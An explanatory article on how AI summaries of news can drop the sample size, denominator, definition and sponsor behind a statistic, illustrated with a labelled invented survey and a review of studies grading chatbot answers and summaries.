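# Whether AI summaries of news drop the sample, denominator and definition behind a statistic, and how to test for it

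## What a reader needs in order to interpret a statistic in the news

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can condense a news article into a few sentences. Many people now get some of their news this way. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, writes that people looking for political information increasingly receive "automated summaries, generated interpretations and synthesised answers" instead of weighing sources themselves.

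Many news articles report a statistic, such as the share of patients who improved, the average price of a house, or the percentage of voters who back a policy. Readers can't interpret the number without a few other facts, like how many people the researchers asked, who those people were, what the percentage is a percentage of, what counted as a case, and who paid for the work. Each fact of this kind is a *context item*, and an article may contain half a dozen of them. A summary is short, so it has to leave something out. If it keeps the number but drops the context items, the number looks complete even though readers lack the facts they need to interpret it.

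### An invented survey article

The article below is invented, as are the survey and the insurer in it.

> **Most gig workers have worked while ill, survey finds**
>
> Sixty-two per cent of gig workers have worked while ill, according to a new survey. Researchers surveyed 1,204 adults online from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Of these, 212 had done gig work in the past year, and 131 of those 212 had worked while ill. The survey's definition of gig work included selling second-hand goods online. An insurer that sells sick-pay cover commissioned the research.

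This item is fairly honest for a short news story. The headline is stronger than the evidence supports, but a careful reader can find most of the reasons for doubt in the text.

The *denominator* of a percentage is the total it is a share of. Here it is the 212 people who had done gig work, of whom 131, or 62%, had worked while ill. Those 131 people are also 11% of all 1,204 adults in the survey. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only "62% have worked while ill" cannot tell which group the figure describes. The 11% counts only adults who had both done gig work and worked while ill. The share of all surveyed adults who had worked while ill is unknown, because the article gives no figure for the other 992.

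The *sample size* is the number of people or cases that the researchers measured. The invented article has two sample sizes, 1,204 for the whole survey and 212 for the headline figure of 62%. Without the second, a reader cannot tell whether 62% means 131 people out of 212 or 8 out of 13.

The *population* is the whole group that the sample is meant to represent. For the full survey that is adults, and for the 62% it is adults who did gig work in the past year. The population is easy to confuse with the denominator, which is the much smaller group of 212 people who answered. If the insurer had surveyed only its own customers, it could have gotten the same 62%, but the figure would have been weak evidence about gig workers in general.

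The *category boundary* is the rule for what counts as a case. Most readers will take "gig worker" to mean a courier or a taxi driver. Under the invented survey's rule, an office worker who sold a coat on an auction site and later went to the office with a cold is also counted among the 131. How much this matters depends on how many of the 212 only sold goods, a number the article does not give. If half of them did, the true rate among the other 106, the drivers, couriers and the like, could be anywhere from 24% (if every seller had worked while ill) to 100%.

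When an article doesn't define a figure, even a press regulator can misjudge how readers will understand it. The Week in Polls, a newsletter about opinion polling, describes a complaint about a British newspaper article that put "the cost of a petrol car" at around £22,000. The regulator, IPSO, at first rejected the complaint, reasoning that readers would not take the figure for the average price. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, then had YouGov survey readers. Almost two-thirds believed that the newspaper meant the average price, and 16% did not. IPSO reopened the case. The group wanted a particular answer from the survey, so YouGov's question wording is worth checking, but the gap is wide.

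The *sponsor* is whoever commissioned or paid for the survey or study. An insurer that sells sick-pay cover benefits from a headline about people who work while ill. The 62% may still be true, but a reader has reason to ask why the survey counted coat-sellers as gig workers, and whether the insurer asked ten other questions and published only the most favourable answer.

A recent British case involved polls whose sponsor was not disclosed, though nobody has shown that their numbers were wrong. In September 2026 Channel 4 News alleged that the political party Reform UK had commissioned three polls from the firm JL Partners, and that an undercover team posing as a wealthy American donor had paid for them. Two newspapers had reported the results without knowing of the party's involvement, according to Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions*. The British Polling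 Council, to which many UK pollsters belong, said there had clearly been breaches of its disclosure rule. JL Partners said it had known of a relationship between the paying company and the party but not its nature or extent, and stood by the accuracy of its work. Reform denied wrongdoing and called the affair a hoax. In PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), Alastair McCapra, who heads the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, noted that nobody had suggested the polling was inaccurate, but objected that readers can weigh a poll properly only if they know the interests behind it.

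A context item is *material* if leaving it out would change what a reasonable reader concludes from the statistic. A tester has to judge this article by article. In the invented article, the denominator, the category boundary and the sponsor are all probably material.

### What the sample size can and cannot tell a reader

Sample size is the context item with the most mathematics behind it. If researchers draw *n* people at random from a population, and a share *p* of them give some answer, then the share in the whole population will usually be close to *p*. The *margin of sampling error* says how close:

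margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of the same size. For large samples, those results follow a bell curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. So in about 95 samples out of 100, the true share falls within the margin on either side of the sample's figure.

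For the full invented survey, pollsters would take p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, and quote one cautious margin for every question. That margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,204), or about ±2.8 percentage points. The 62% in the headline, however, comes from only 212 gig workers. Its margin is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 212), or about ±6.5 points, which puts the true figure between roughly 55% and 68%. A reader who sees "1,204 adults" beside "62% of gig workers" will think the figure is more than twice as precise as it is. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the insurer would need about 1,150 gig workers to get their margin down to 2.8 points. At the rate they turned up in this survey, that means questioning some 6,500 adults.

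The margin of sampling error assumes random sampling and covers only chance variation in who is selected. The standard example of what it leaves out is the 1936 election poll by *Literary Digest*, an American magazine known for predicting presidential elections from huge postal polls. Philippou (2021) recounts in *Why Do Polls Fail?* that the magazine mailed 10 million questionnaires to owners of cars and telephones and got 2,376,523 back. It forecast a 3-to-2 landslide for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The forecast missed by around 20 points, although the formula gives a margin of sampling error of only about 0.06 of a percentage point for that many returns. George Gallup correctly predicted Roosevelt's win from some 50,000 responses to a sample built to match the electorate.

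The poll failed for two reasons. The mailing list was a poor *sampling frame* (the list from which researchers draw a sample), since many voters in 1936 had neither a car nor a telephone. Also, the people who replied, about a quarter of those polled, differed from those who did not, which Philippou considers the more important cause. Historians of the poll disagree about the role of the mailing list. Squire used a 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had taken part, and found that both the list and the response were biased. Squire concluded, however, that the magazine would at least have picked the right winner if everyone on the list had replied. Bryson rejects the mailing-list explanation altogether.

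Nonresponse is far worse now. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examine a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 that reached 1,532 registered voters and carried a margin of ±2.8 points. The callers had tried more than 113,000 voters, so about 1.4% of them answered. Dominitz and Manski propose a total margin of error for a two-candidate race. With *r* as the response rate and *N* as the number who answer, it is

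total margin = ½ × √(r² / N + (1 − r)²)

The first term under the root is sampling error, which shrinks as *N* grows. The second is the possible bias from people who did not answer, which extra interviews at the same response rate do not reduce. For the *Times* poll, the formula gives a margin of about 49 points, too wide for the poll to be informative. This is a deliberately extreme case because it assumes that the pollster knows nothing about the people who refused. Dominitz and Manski also show how partial knowledge narrows the range. Pollsters do have such knowledge, and their forecasts rarely miss by close to 49 points. But the published ±2.8 does not account for possible bias from the 98.6% who did not take part.

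The invented survey is weaker still because its panel members chose themselves. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, does not let members report a margin of error alone for such a sample. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires them either to define the measure of precision and explain in detail the statistical model behind it, or to state that they used a non-probability method, give no measure of precision, and say what that may mean for the conclusions. The ±6.5 points is best read as a rough minimum, the uncertainty that would remain if everything else about the survey had gone right.

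Election pollsters can check their estimates against the election result, without relying on a formula, but a survey estimate of how many gig workers worked while ill has no such result to be checked against. The British Polling Council has its members publish a statement with their voting-intention polls, based on past performance, that there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate and a 2 in 3 chance that it lies within 2.

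### What pollsters and journalists are told to disclose

Pollsters have long agreed that the public should be able to see these facts. AAPOR members must release most of them together with the results. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lists what every published report of a member's findings must include. For newsrooms, the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys* reprints tips from the Associated Press (AP) stylebook, which many American newspapers follow.

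| Context item | AAPOR | British Polling Council | AP Stylebook tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | At release, with the original funder if different | In every published report | The source should have no stake in the result |
| Population | At release, with the rules that define it | In every published report | In the model sentence |
| Total sample size | At release | In every published report | In the model sentence |
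| Size of a subgroup | Within 30 days of a request | In tables online within two working days, or on request | No mention |
| Question wording | At release | In the report where practical, and in the tables | The pollster must disclose it |

The disclosure rules are weak on the size of subgroups. An AAPOR member could publish the 62% in the invented article and withhold the 212 until somebody asked, even though the 212 does more than any other number to put the headline in proportion. The British rules require reports to include the percentages on which the conclusions rest, but readers can't work out the denominator from a percentage. Advice to journalists partly fills this gap. In its guide for reporters, AAPOR tells them to find out whether a result comes from everyone interviewed or only a subset, since the margin of error differs. According to HuffPost's *5 Tips For Reading The Polls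 Like A Pro*, the AP does not report results for a subgroup of fewer than 100 people, a minimum that the 212 would meet.

The table has no row for the category boundary because none of these documents treats it as a separate item. A reader has to find it in the question wording, which in Britain may appear only in the online tables.

Most of these duties fall on researchers rather than on the journalists who write the news. British Polling Council members promise to "endeavour" to get newspapers and broadcasters to include the required items. ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, sets a similar minimum for any published report: the research company, sponsor, population, sample size, mode of interview and dates. The Australian Press Council, which addresses publications directly, warns editors about open-access online polls with self-selected respondents and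 says that reports should not imply that panels or straw polls represent a whole population.

The AP's tips are stricter. A poll should come from a source without a stake in the outcome and should represent the population, usually through random sampling. The invented survey meets neither requirement, so an editor who followed the tips would not run it. If a poll meets both, a story that relies heavily on its results must briefly describe the method. The model sentence gives the number of adults (1,020), the dates, the panel they came from and the population it represents. It is 28 words long, which suggests that the context needs little space.

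A news article can include the context for a statistic without giving it prominence. Dominitz and Manski describe a *New York Times* article of May 2024 headlined "Trump Leads in Five Key States". It reported interviews with 4,097 voters, from calls to about 410,000. The article mentioned the response rate briefly, near the end, and did not discuss the bias it might cause. Journalists were putting context near the end of articles well before chatbots began to summarise them.

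### A wrong number, an omission and a misattached figure

A summary of the invented article could go wrong in three ways, and a test that lumps them together will mislead whoever runs it.

The most obvious error is a wrong number. If the figure in the article is 62%, a summary that reads "A survey found that 26% of gig workers have worked while ill" has swapped two digits, and anyone with the article can see the mistake.

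An *omission* is a context item that is in the source article but not in the summary. The summary "A survey found that 62% of gig workers have worked while ill" contains no error, but it omits the 212 people, the opt-in panel, the second-hand goods and the insurer. The invented article gives no interview dates, so their absence from a summary is not an omission. Similarly, a summary of the two British newspaper reports could not have omitted Reform UK's role, because the papers did not know of it.

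A *misattached figure* is a correct number joined to the wrong denominator, group or definition. "A survey of 1,204 gig workers found that 62% have worked while ill" is false, although both numbers appear in the article. "62% of gig workers have worked while ill, compared with 11% of all adults" is also false, because both percentages count the same 131 people and so can't be used to compare two groups. This error is harder to spot than a swapped digit because someone who checks each number against the article will find it there.

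Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) arrived at much the same divisions in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* by reviewing 34 earlier works on misleading data and then annotating 700 real claims, charts and articles. Their taxonomy has separate entries for an incorrect value, a number tied to the wrong timeframe, population or sample size ("inaccurate metadata"), and a claim that leaves out its boundaries ("scope ambiguity"), such as a statement that unemployment fell by 5% with no mention of whose or when. They class the first two as numerical inaccuracy and the third as ambiguity, because the value itself may be correct. Another entry, "denominator mismatch", covers comparisons like the one between 62% and 11%. Much of their material came from fact-checkers' files and websites known for disputed claims, so it shows that these faults occur but is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary news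 or AI summaries.

The distinction matters because developers usually test summaries with a *faithfulness check*, which determines whether the source supports the summary's claims. This check should catch the 26% and, if it is good enough, the 1,204 gig workers. But the bare sentence about 62% of gig workers will pass, because that claim is in the article.

### Summarising an article and answering a question

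People get news statistics from chatbots in two ways. They paste in or link to an article and ask for a summary, or they ask a question, such as how many gig workers work while ill, and the chatbot searches the web and writes an answer. Full Fact mentions summaries and synthesised answers together, and they may look identical to a reader.

Summarizing a supplied article and answering a question from a search are different problems for a tester. Suppose a chatbot answers the question with the 62% figure but doesn't name the insurer as sponsor. It may have read the full article and dropped the sponsor, found another outlet's rewrite that never named the sponsor, or merged three pages, only one of which named it. An omission is a fact that was in the source but not in the answer, so a tester can't count omissions without knowing what the source was. When the tester supplies the article, the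 model has every context item in it, so the model must have left out any that are missing from the summary. In a search, the model also has to choose pages, and a model that keeps context well when given an article could still choose badly.

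## What studies have found about context lost in AI summaries

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how often AI summaries of news keep the sample size, denominator, definition or sponsor behind a statistic. Measuring this would require listing the context items in a set of articles, having models summarise those articles, and counting which items the summaries kept. Studies of related questions give reason to expect that summaries lose context. Journalists have graded chatbots' answers to news questions, partly for missing context. Two researchers have counted how often summaries of scientific papers reach a broader conclusion than the paper does. In other studies, people have rated model summaries against human ones.

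The closest measurement on news text comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which scored how similar summaries were to the beginning, middle and end of their sources. The sources included a collection of news interviews. Average similarity to the beginning ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 across models and datasets, compared with 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. In the news interviews, between 4.0% and 6.1% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by at least 5%. The bias is small, but it would put context at more risk than headline figures, because reporters often place context low in an article, as the *New York Times* did with the response rate of its May 2024 poll. However, a summary can score as very similar to the end of an article and still omit a particular fact given there, such as a poll's sponsor.

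### Answers to news questions

The largest body of evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 core questions. The questions came from audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Who is the Pope?" Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then graded 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

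Context was one of five criteria, alongside accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising. The journalists had to decide whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context, or enough of the relevant perspectives, to understand it. They could record no issues, some issues or significant issues, and an issue was significant if it had a material effect. The EBU's raw counts give this picture:

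| Assistant | Answers | Significant context issues | Some context issues | No context issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 68 (10%) | 199 (29%) | 399 (59%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 157 (23%) | 245 (36%) | 272 (40%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 85 (13%) | 214 (32%) | 367 (54%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 66 (10%) | 181 (27%) | 429 (63%) |
| All four | 2,709 | 376 (14%) | 839 (31%) | 1,467 (54%) |

(The journalists chose "don't know" for the other 27 answers.)

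In this study, 14% of answers had a significant context problem, and 45% had at least a minor one. Press reports have quoted a different 45% figure from the study, which is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, most often sourcing.

Copilot did worst by a wide margin. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four. That is plausible, but the broadcasters did not ask any assistant for answers of different lengths, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of Copilot's other differences.

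Individual broadcasters reported rates between 4% and 24%. Each rate is based on only about 120 core answers, so even if the true rate were 14% everywhere, sampling error would put nearly all the broadcasters between about 8% and 20%. The rest of the spread probably reflects real differences in how well the assistants work in each language or how strictly the journalists graded. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries, and that graders may have read the scale differently despite shared briefings and examples.

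The BBC ran a first round in December 2024, and its results can be roughly compared with the second. The share of BBC answers with significant context issues fell from 22% of 362 to 13% of 237. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the two rounds differed. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The broadcasters also had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. Gemini improved most, from 36% to 5%, while Copilot and Perplexity stayed at about 24% and 14%. With around 60 BBC answers per assistant, Gemini's 5% is about three answers, and its rate across all the broadcasters was 13%.

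A tester can't use the 14% as an estimate of how often statistics lose their context, because the criterion was very broad. It covered serious omissions that did not involve a denominator. In one of the EBU's examples, Copilot described the recovery of a sunken superyacht without mentioning that a diver had died during the preparations. In another, it reported only one side of a radio debate about Chinese exports. Many of the questions also did not call for a statistic, and the EBU does not give a separate rate for answers that contained one.

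The assistants were also answering questions rather than summarising supplied articles, so some of the missing context may never have been in the pages they found. There was no human baseline of same-length answers written by journalists and graded blind, so it's unclear how much of the 14% is due to brevity. The graders worked for broadcasters that want AI companies to treat their journalism differently. Hiding the assistants' names guards against bias between Copilot and Gemini, but not against a general dislike of chatbots.

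### Statistics that lost their context

The EBU's individual cases are more useful here than its percentages. The clearest came from VRT, Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, which asked "Is climate change getting better?" ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the "219 analyzed extreme weather events" of 2024. A reader who divides the two numbers gets 11% and will conclude that climate change worsened about one in nine extreme events.

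ChatGPT's source described work by World Weather Attribution, a research group that had recorded 219 weather disasters and had enough information to investigate 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

Both the 219 and the 25 are in the source, but ChatGPT described the 219 as "analyzed" when that was true of the 29. The EBU treats this as missing context. It is also a misattached figure, because the summary gives the 25 the wrong denominator.

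If ChatGPT had written "recorded" instead of "analyzed", every word would be true and the sentence would pass a faithfulness check, but readers would still conclude that climate change intensified 11% of the disasters. The source only supports a range of 11% to 98% for all 219, because the group did not investigate the other 190 in detail, and climate change may have intensified none or all of them. Readers also can't apply the 86% to all 219, because the group chose its 29 based on the information available, and well-documented disasters may differ from the rest.

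Two answers to the question about the Myanmar earthquake left out a probability. Soon after the earthquake, the US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity's answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai included the range but added only that nobody had officially confirmed the figures, which makes a forecast sound like a death count awaiting confirmation. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE was that the agency had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. RTVE objected that a correct account would have included the 35%.

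Gemini's sentence is not false, since "could" is compatible with almost any probability. But a reader needs the 35% to interpret the 10,000, just as a reader of the invented survey needs the 212 to interpret the 62%. The forecast left a 65% chance that the toll would fall outside the range. Across the assistants, 47% of answers to this question had a significant issue other than sourcing, the second-worst result among the 30 questions.

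In a third case, RTBF, Belgium's French-language broadcaster, asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu. Copilot replied that outbreaks in mammals had doubled in the past year, called this worrying, and linked to a page of search results. It gave no count, so a reader can't tell whether outbreaks rose from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. RTBF's evaluator complained about missing context, but the published comment is about how the virus spreads and whether it can reach humans, and doesn't mention the missing baseline. Asking graders a general question about "sufficient context" may not prompt them to check for a baseline.

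AI companies have released new models since the broadcasters collected these answers. The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. The time needed to check answers may be part of the reason. The EBU's journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours and that the assistants' poor sourcing made the evidence harder to find.

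*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots got the facts right when asked about the news. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. A chatbot that answered "62%" to a question about the gig-worker survey would score full marks on such a test, even if it left out the sample, denominator and definition.

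### Summaries of scientific papers

A summary can also lose context by turning a finding about particular people into a claim about people in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 600 were of full-length medical articles. Unlike the EBU's broadcasters, they gave the models the text to summarize.

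They coded each text by its grammar. A conclusion counted as *generalised* if it had any of three features, which are easy to illustrate with the invented survey:

- It is *generic*, meaning that it describes a whole category in the present tense without a quantifier, as in "Gig workers work while ill".
- It reports a result in the present tense where the researchers used the past, which extends the finding beyond the people they studied.
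- It recommends an action, as in "Gig workers should buy sick-pay cover".

A conclusion with none of these was classed as *restricted*. Two people coded the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing which were summaries. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the source's own conclusions were justified.

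Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table below gives the number of each model's summaries of those 100 abstracts that contained one, with a column for each prompt: a plain request to summarise, a request to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
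| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

The Claude models performed best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarising science because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence for this is convincing for Claude 2 but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the 20 in the source abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet the paper classes it among the models that overgeneralise. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05, but neither met the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.025.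 With 100 summaries each, both models probably broadened some conclusions.

The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised all 200 abstracts in response to a plain request, it made this change 51 times, moved from past to present tense 41 times, and added a recommendation 5 times. In one of the paper's examples, a trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide beat placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body-mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in such patients, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body-mass index.

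Across the abstracts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may have backfired in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they say this is untested. A simpler explanation is that the prompt didn't mention scope, so a model could comply by getting every number right and still write a conclusion that applies to all patients.

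The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and 0 is the least random setting. Few readers can apply this finding, since many chat apps do not let users change the temperature.

People are most likely to quote the paper's odds ratio of 4.85 (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), which compares AI summaries of full-length medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The paper's abstract gives the result as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 20% of the expert summaries had generalised, their odds would be 0.25, and 4.85 times that is about 1.21, which corresponds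 to a probability of 55%, less than three times 20%.

This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, all of which had overgeneralised on the abstracts, and no Claude model. The human summaries were written by specialists for other specialists. A university press office, or a reporter on a one-hour deadline, might have done no better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and cite earlier research in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated too.

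Their results are indirect evidence about context items, because a change in grammar doesn't always mean a loss of context. In one example that the paper counts as an overgeneralisation, the original abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek's summary used "is associated" but kept both the population and the comparison, so a reader lost little that matters. A summary can also lose context without being counted as an overgeneralisation. "In a new survey, 62% of gig workers had worked while ill" would count as restricted, because it has a quantifier, is in the past tense and makes no recommendation. But it drops the denominator, the sponsor and the rest, so a model could get a perfect score on this measure while losing every context item in the invented article.

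Outside commentators have raised other limits. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, called the study careful and interesting, but stressed how specific its definition of overgeneralisation is and advised taking the conclusions "with a grain of salt". In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, who runs the company Private AI, wanted tests on non-English texts and on which types of claim models broaden most. Another expert in the same article thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results, which is a fair complaint because the study tested only three prompts. The request for accuracy that backfired was only one wording, so its failure does not show that instructions in general are useless.

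The newest summaries in the study date from March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on models released in 2026. A follow-up on a related question, *Generics in science communication* (2026), had models, laypeople and scientists rate scientific conclusions, including generic ones. The models gave higher ratings than either group of people, which raises the possibility that models overuse generic claims because they overrate their credibility. But the models were rating sentences rather than writing summaries, so the result does not show whether current models still broaden conclusions as often as ChatGPT-4o did.

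### Whether models summarise as well as people

Researchers disagree about how models compare with human writers at keeping context. The comparison matters because, if people drop the denominator as often as models do, the loss is a problem with summaries in general, and AI has only made summaries cheaper to produce.

In a 2023 study by Pu, Gao and Wan, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, people preferred AI summaries to human ones. Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired freelance writers to write new summaries of news articles, and found that readers judged the AI summaries broadly comparable. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reviews these findings and reports a large experiment with contrary results.

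The researchers tested five models current in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles about the same event, scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, 200 of them news, three raters read the source and six summaries in random order, one by a human and five by the models. The raters were not told that any summary was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. To qualify, raters had to match experts' scores closely on 20 practice items, and 167 of 787 candidates passed.

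The human summary ranked above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence.

Models may have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write new ones, with up to two hours for each item and no AI help. On 24 groups of news articles, the published summaries beat the average model by 0.38 points on informativeness and 0.32 on faithfulness, while the new ones beat it by 0.44 and 0.38. Twenty-four groups is a small sample, but the human lead grew on all five kinds of material.

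Better prompts helped only a little. On a subset of 120 items, people's summaries beat the models' on informativeness 71% of the time under the standard prompt. This fell to 66% when the models first had to list the most important claims with their evidence, and to 69% when they had to check and revise a draft. A one-sentence prompt raised it to 75%. Temperature made almost no difference, with 71% at 0 and 70% at 0.7. This seems at odds with the 76% reduction that Peters and Chin-Yee found at a lower temperature, although the two studies used different models and measured different things. The result is a reason not to count on a low temperature to preserve context in newer models.

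Liu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found the opposite because people who simply pick a favourite reward fluent prose and don't notice what is missing. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit their own data neatly, because their raters also gave an overall ranking and the human-written summaries came out ahead there too. Perhaps the raters paid attention to content because they scored informativeness and faithfulness before ranking. The two-hour limit and the strict selection of raters may also have mattered.

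Researchers also disagree about whether models or people make more factual errors in summaries. Tam and colleagues (2023) found model summaries of news more factually consistent than human ones. Liu and colleagues reply that checking a summary only against its source counts a writer's correct background knowledge as made up. They ran such a check themselves, using automatic tools that split a summary into claims and look for support for each one in the source. On news, human summaries scored 0.816 and the five models scored 0.737 to 0.763, even though the check gave no credit for background knowledge. Human summaries scored below the models' average only for research papers rewritten for the public, where writers often add explanations.

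These ratings don't count context items. A rater can find a summary informative because it covers four events instead of two, and not notice that a percentage has lost its denominator. The advantage of human summaries may also be smaller for an ordinary news story than for most of the texts Liu and colleagues tested. When they split the research papers by length, LLM judges (language models that grade other models' work) scored human summaries higher on informativeness by 0.54 points for the longest third and 0.18 points for the shortest third. Even a short research paper is many times longer than the invented survey article.

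## Why summaries leave this context out

No study appears to have traced a missing denominator or sponsor to its cause. Researchers have tested several possible causes, though, and the evidence is strongest for a shortage of space. Models given fewer words drop methods and statistics well before they drop the topic. The evidence is indirect for sentence structure, a fact's place in the article and the way the task is framed. Explanations based on how companies train models and build chatbots are still mostly conjecture.

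### A shortage of space

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured what models drop as their summaries get shorter. They had 13 models summarise the same texts in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. The texts came from four collections, none of which contained news articles: 200 abstracts of randomised controlled trials (averaging 290 words), sections of computing papers, sections of astrophysics papers, and transcripts of meetings.

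They then worked out which questions each summary could still answer:

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that a typical summary of each length would answer.
2. The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and kept one from each group, which left 21 for the trial abstracts.
3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question from the full abstract and split the answer into single claims, 6.5 of them on average.
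4. Another model checked each claim for *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. A claim counted as kept if the summary entailed it.

A summary's score on a question is the share of the answer's claims that the summary kept. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on each of six questions, leaving out abstracts that did not answer that question.

| Question about the trial | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
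|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was its main focus? | 28% | 50% | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| What did it imply or recommend? | 23% | 47% | 74% | 84% | 92% |
| Which patients did it concern? | 21% | 34% | 49% | 70% | 88% |
| How were participants selected and divided? | 4% | 9% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| What was its design or setting? | 3% | 8% | 27% | 64% | 88% |
| Which significant statistical results did it report? | 5% | 10% | 24% | 41% | 69% |

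Ten-word summaries keep little of anything, but they already keep much more of the topic than of other information. At 50 words, a plausible length for a chatbot's summary of a news story, GPT-4o kept about three-quarters of the topic and of the recommendations, but only about a quarter of the design and of the statistics. Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same at that length. The ranking of these categories was also stable from run to run, so a user who asks for a second summary of the same length will probably get much the same omissions.

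None of the 21 questions is about sample size, which comes under the selection and division of participants. An example answer in the paper's appendix includes the 766 patients in a diabetes trial and the size of each of its three groups, but also says that the trial was randomised and double-blind and that the patients were adults. A summary could keep the facts about the design and the adult patients, leave out every number and still get a fair score. The 24% at 50 words therefore doesn't mean that 24% of summaries gave the sample size. The share that did could be higher or lower.

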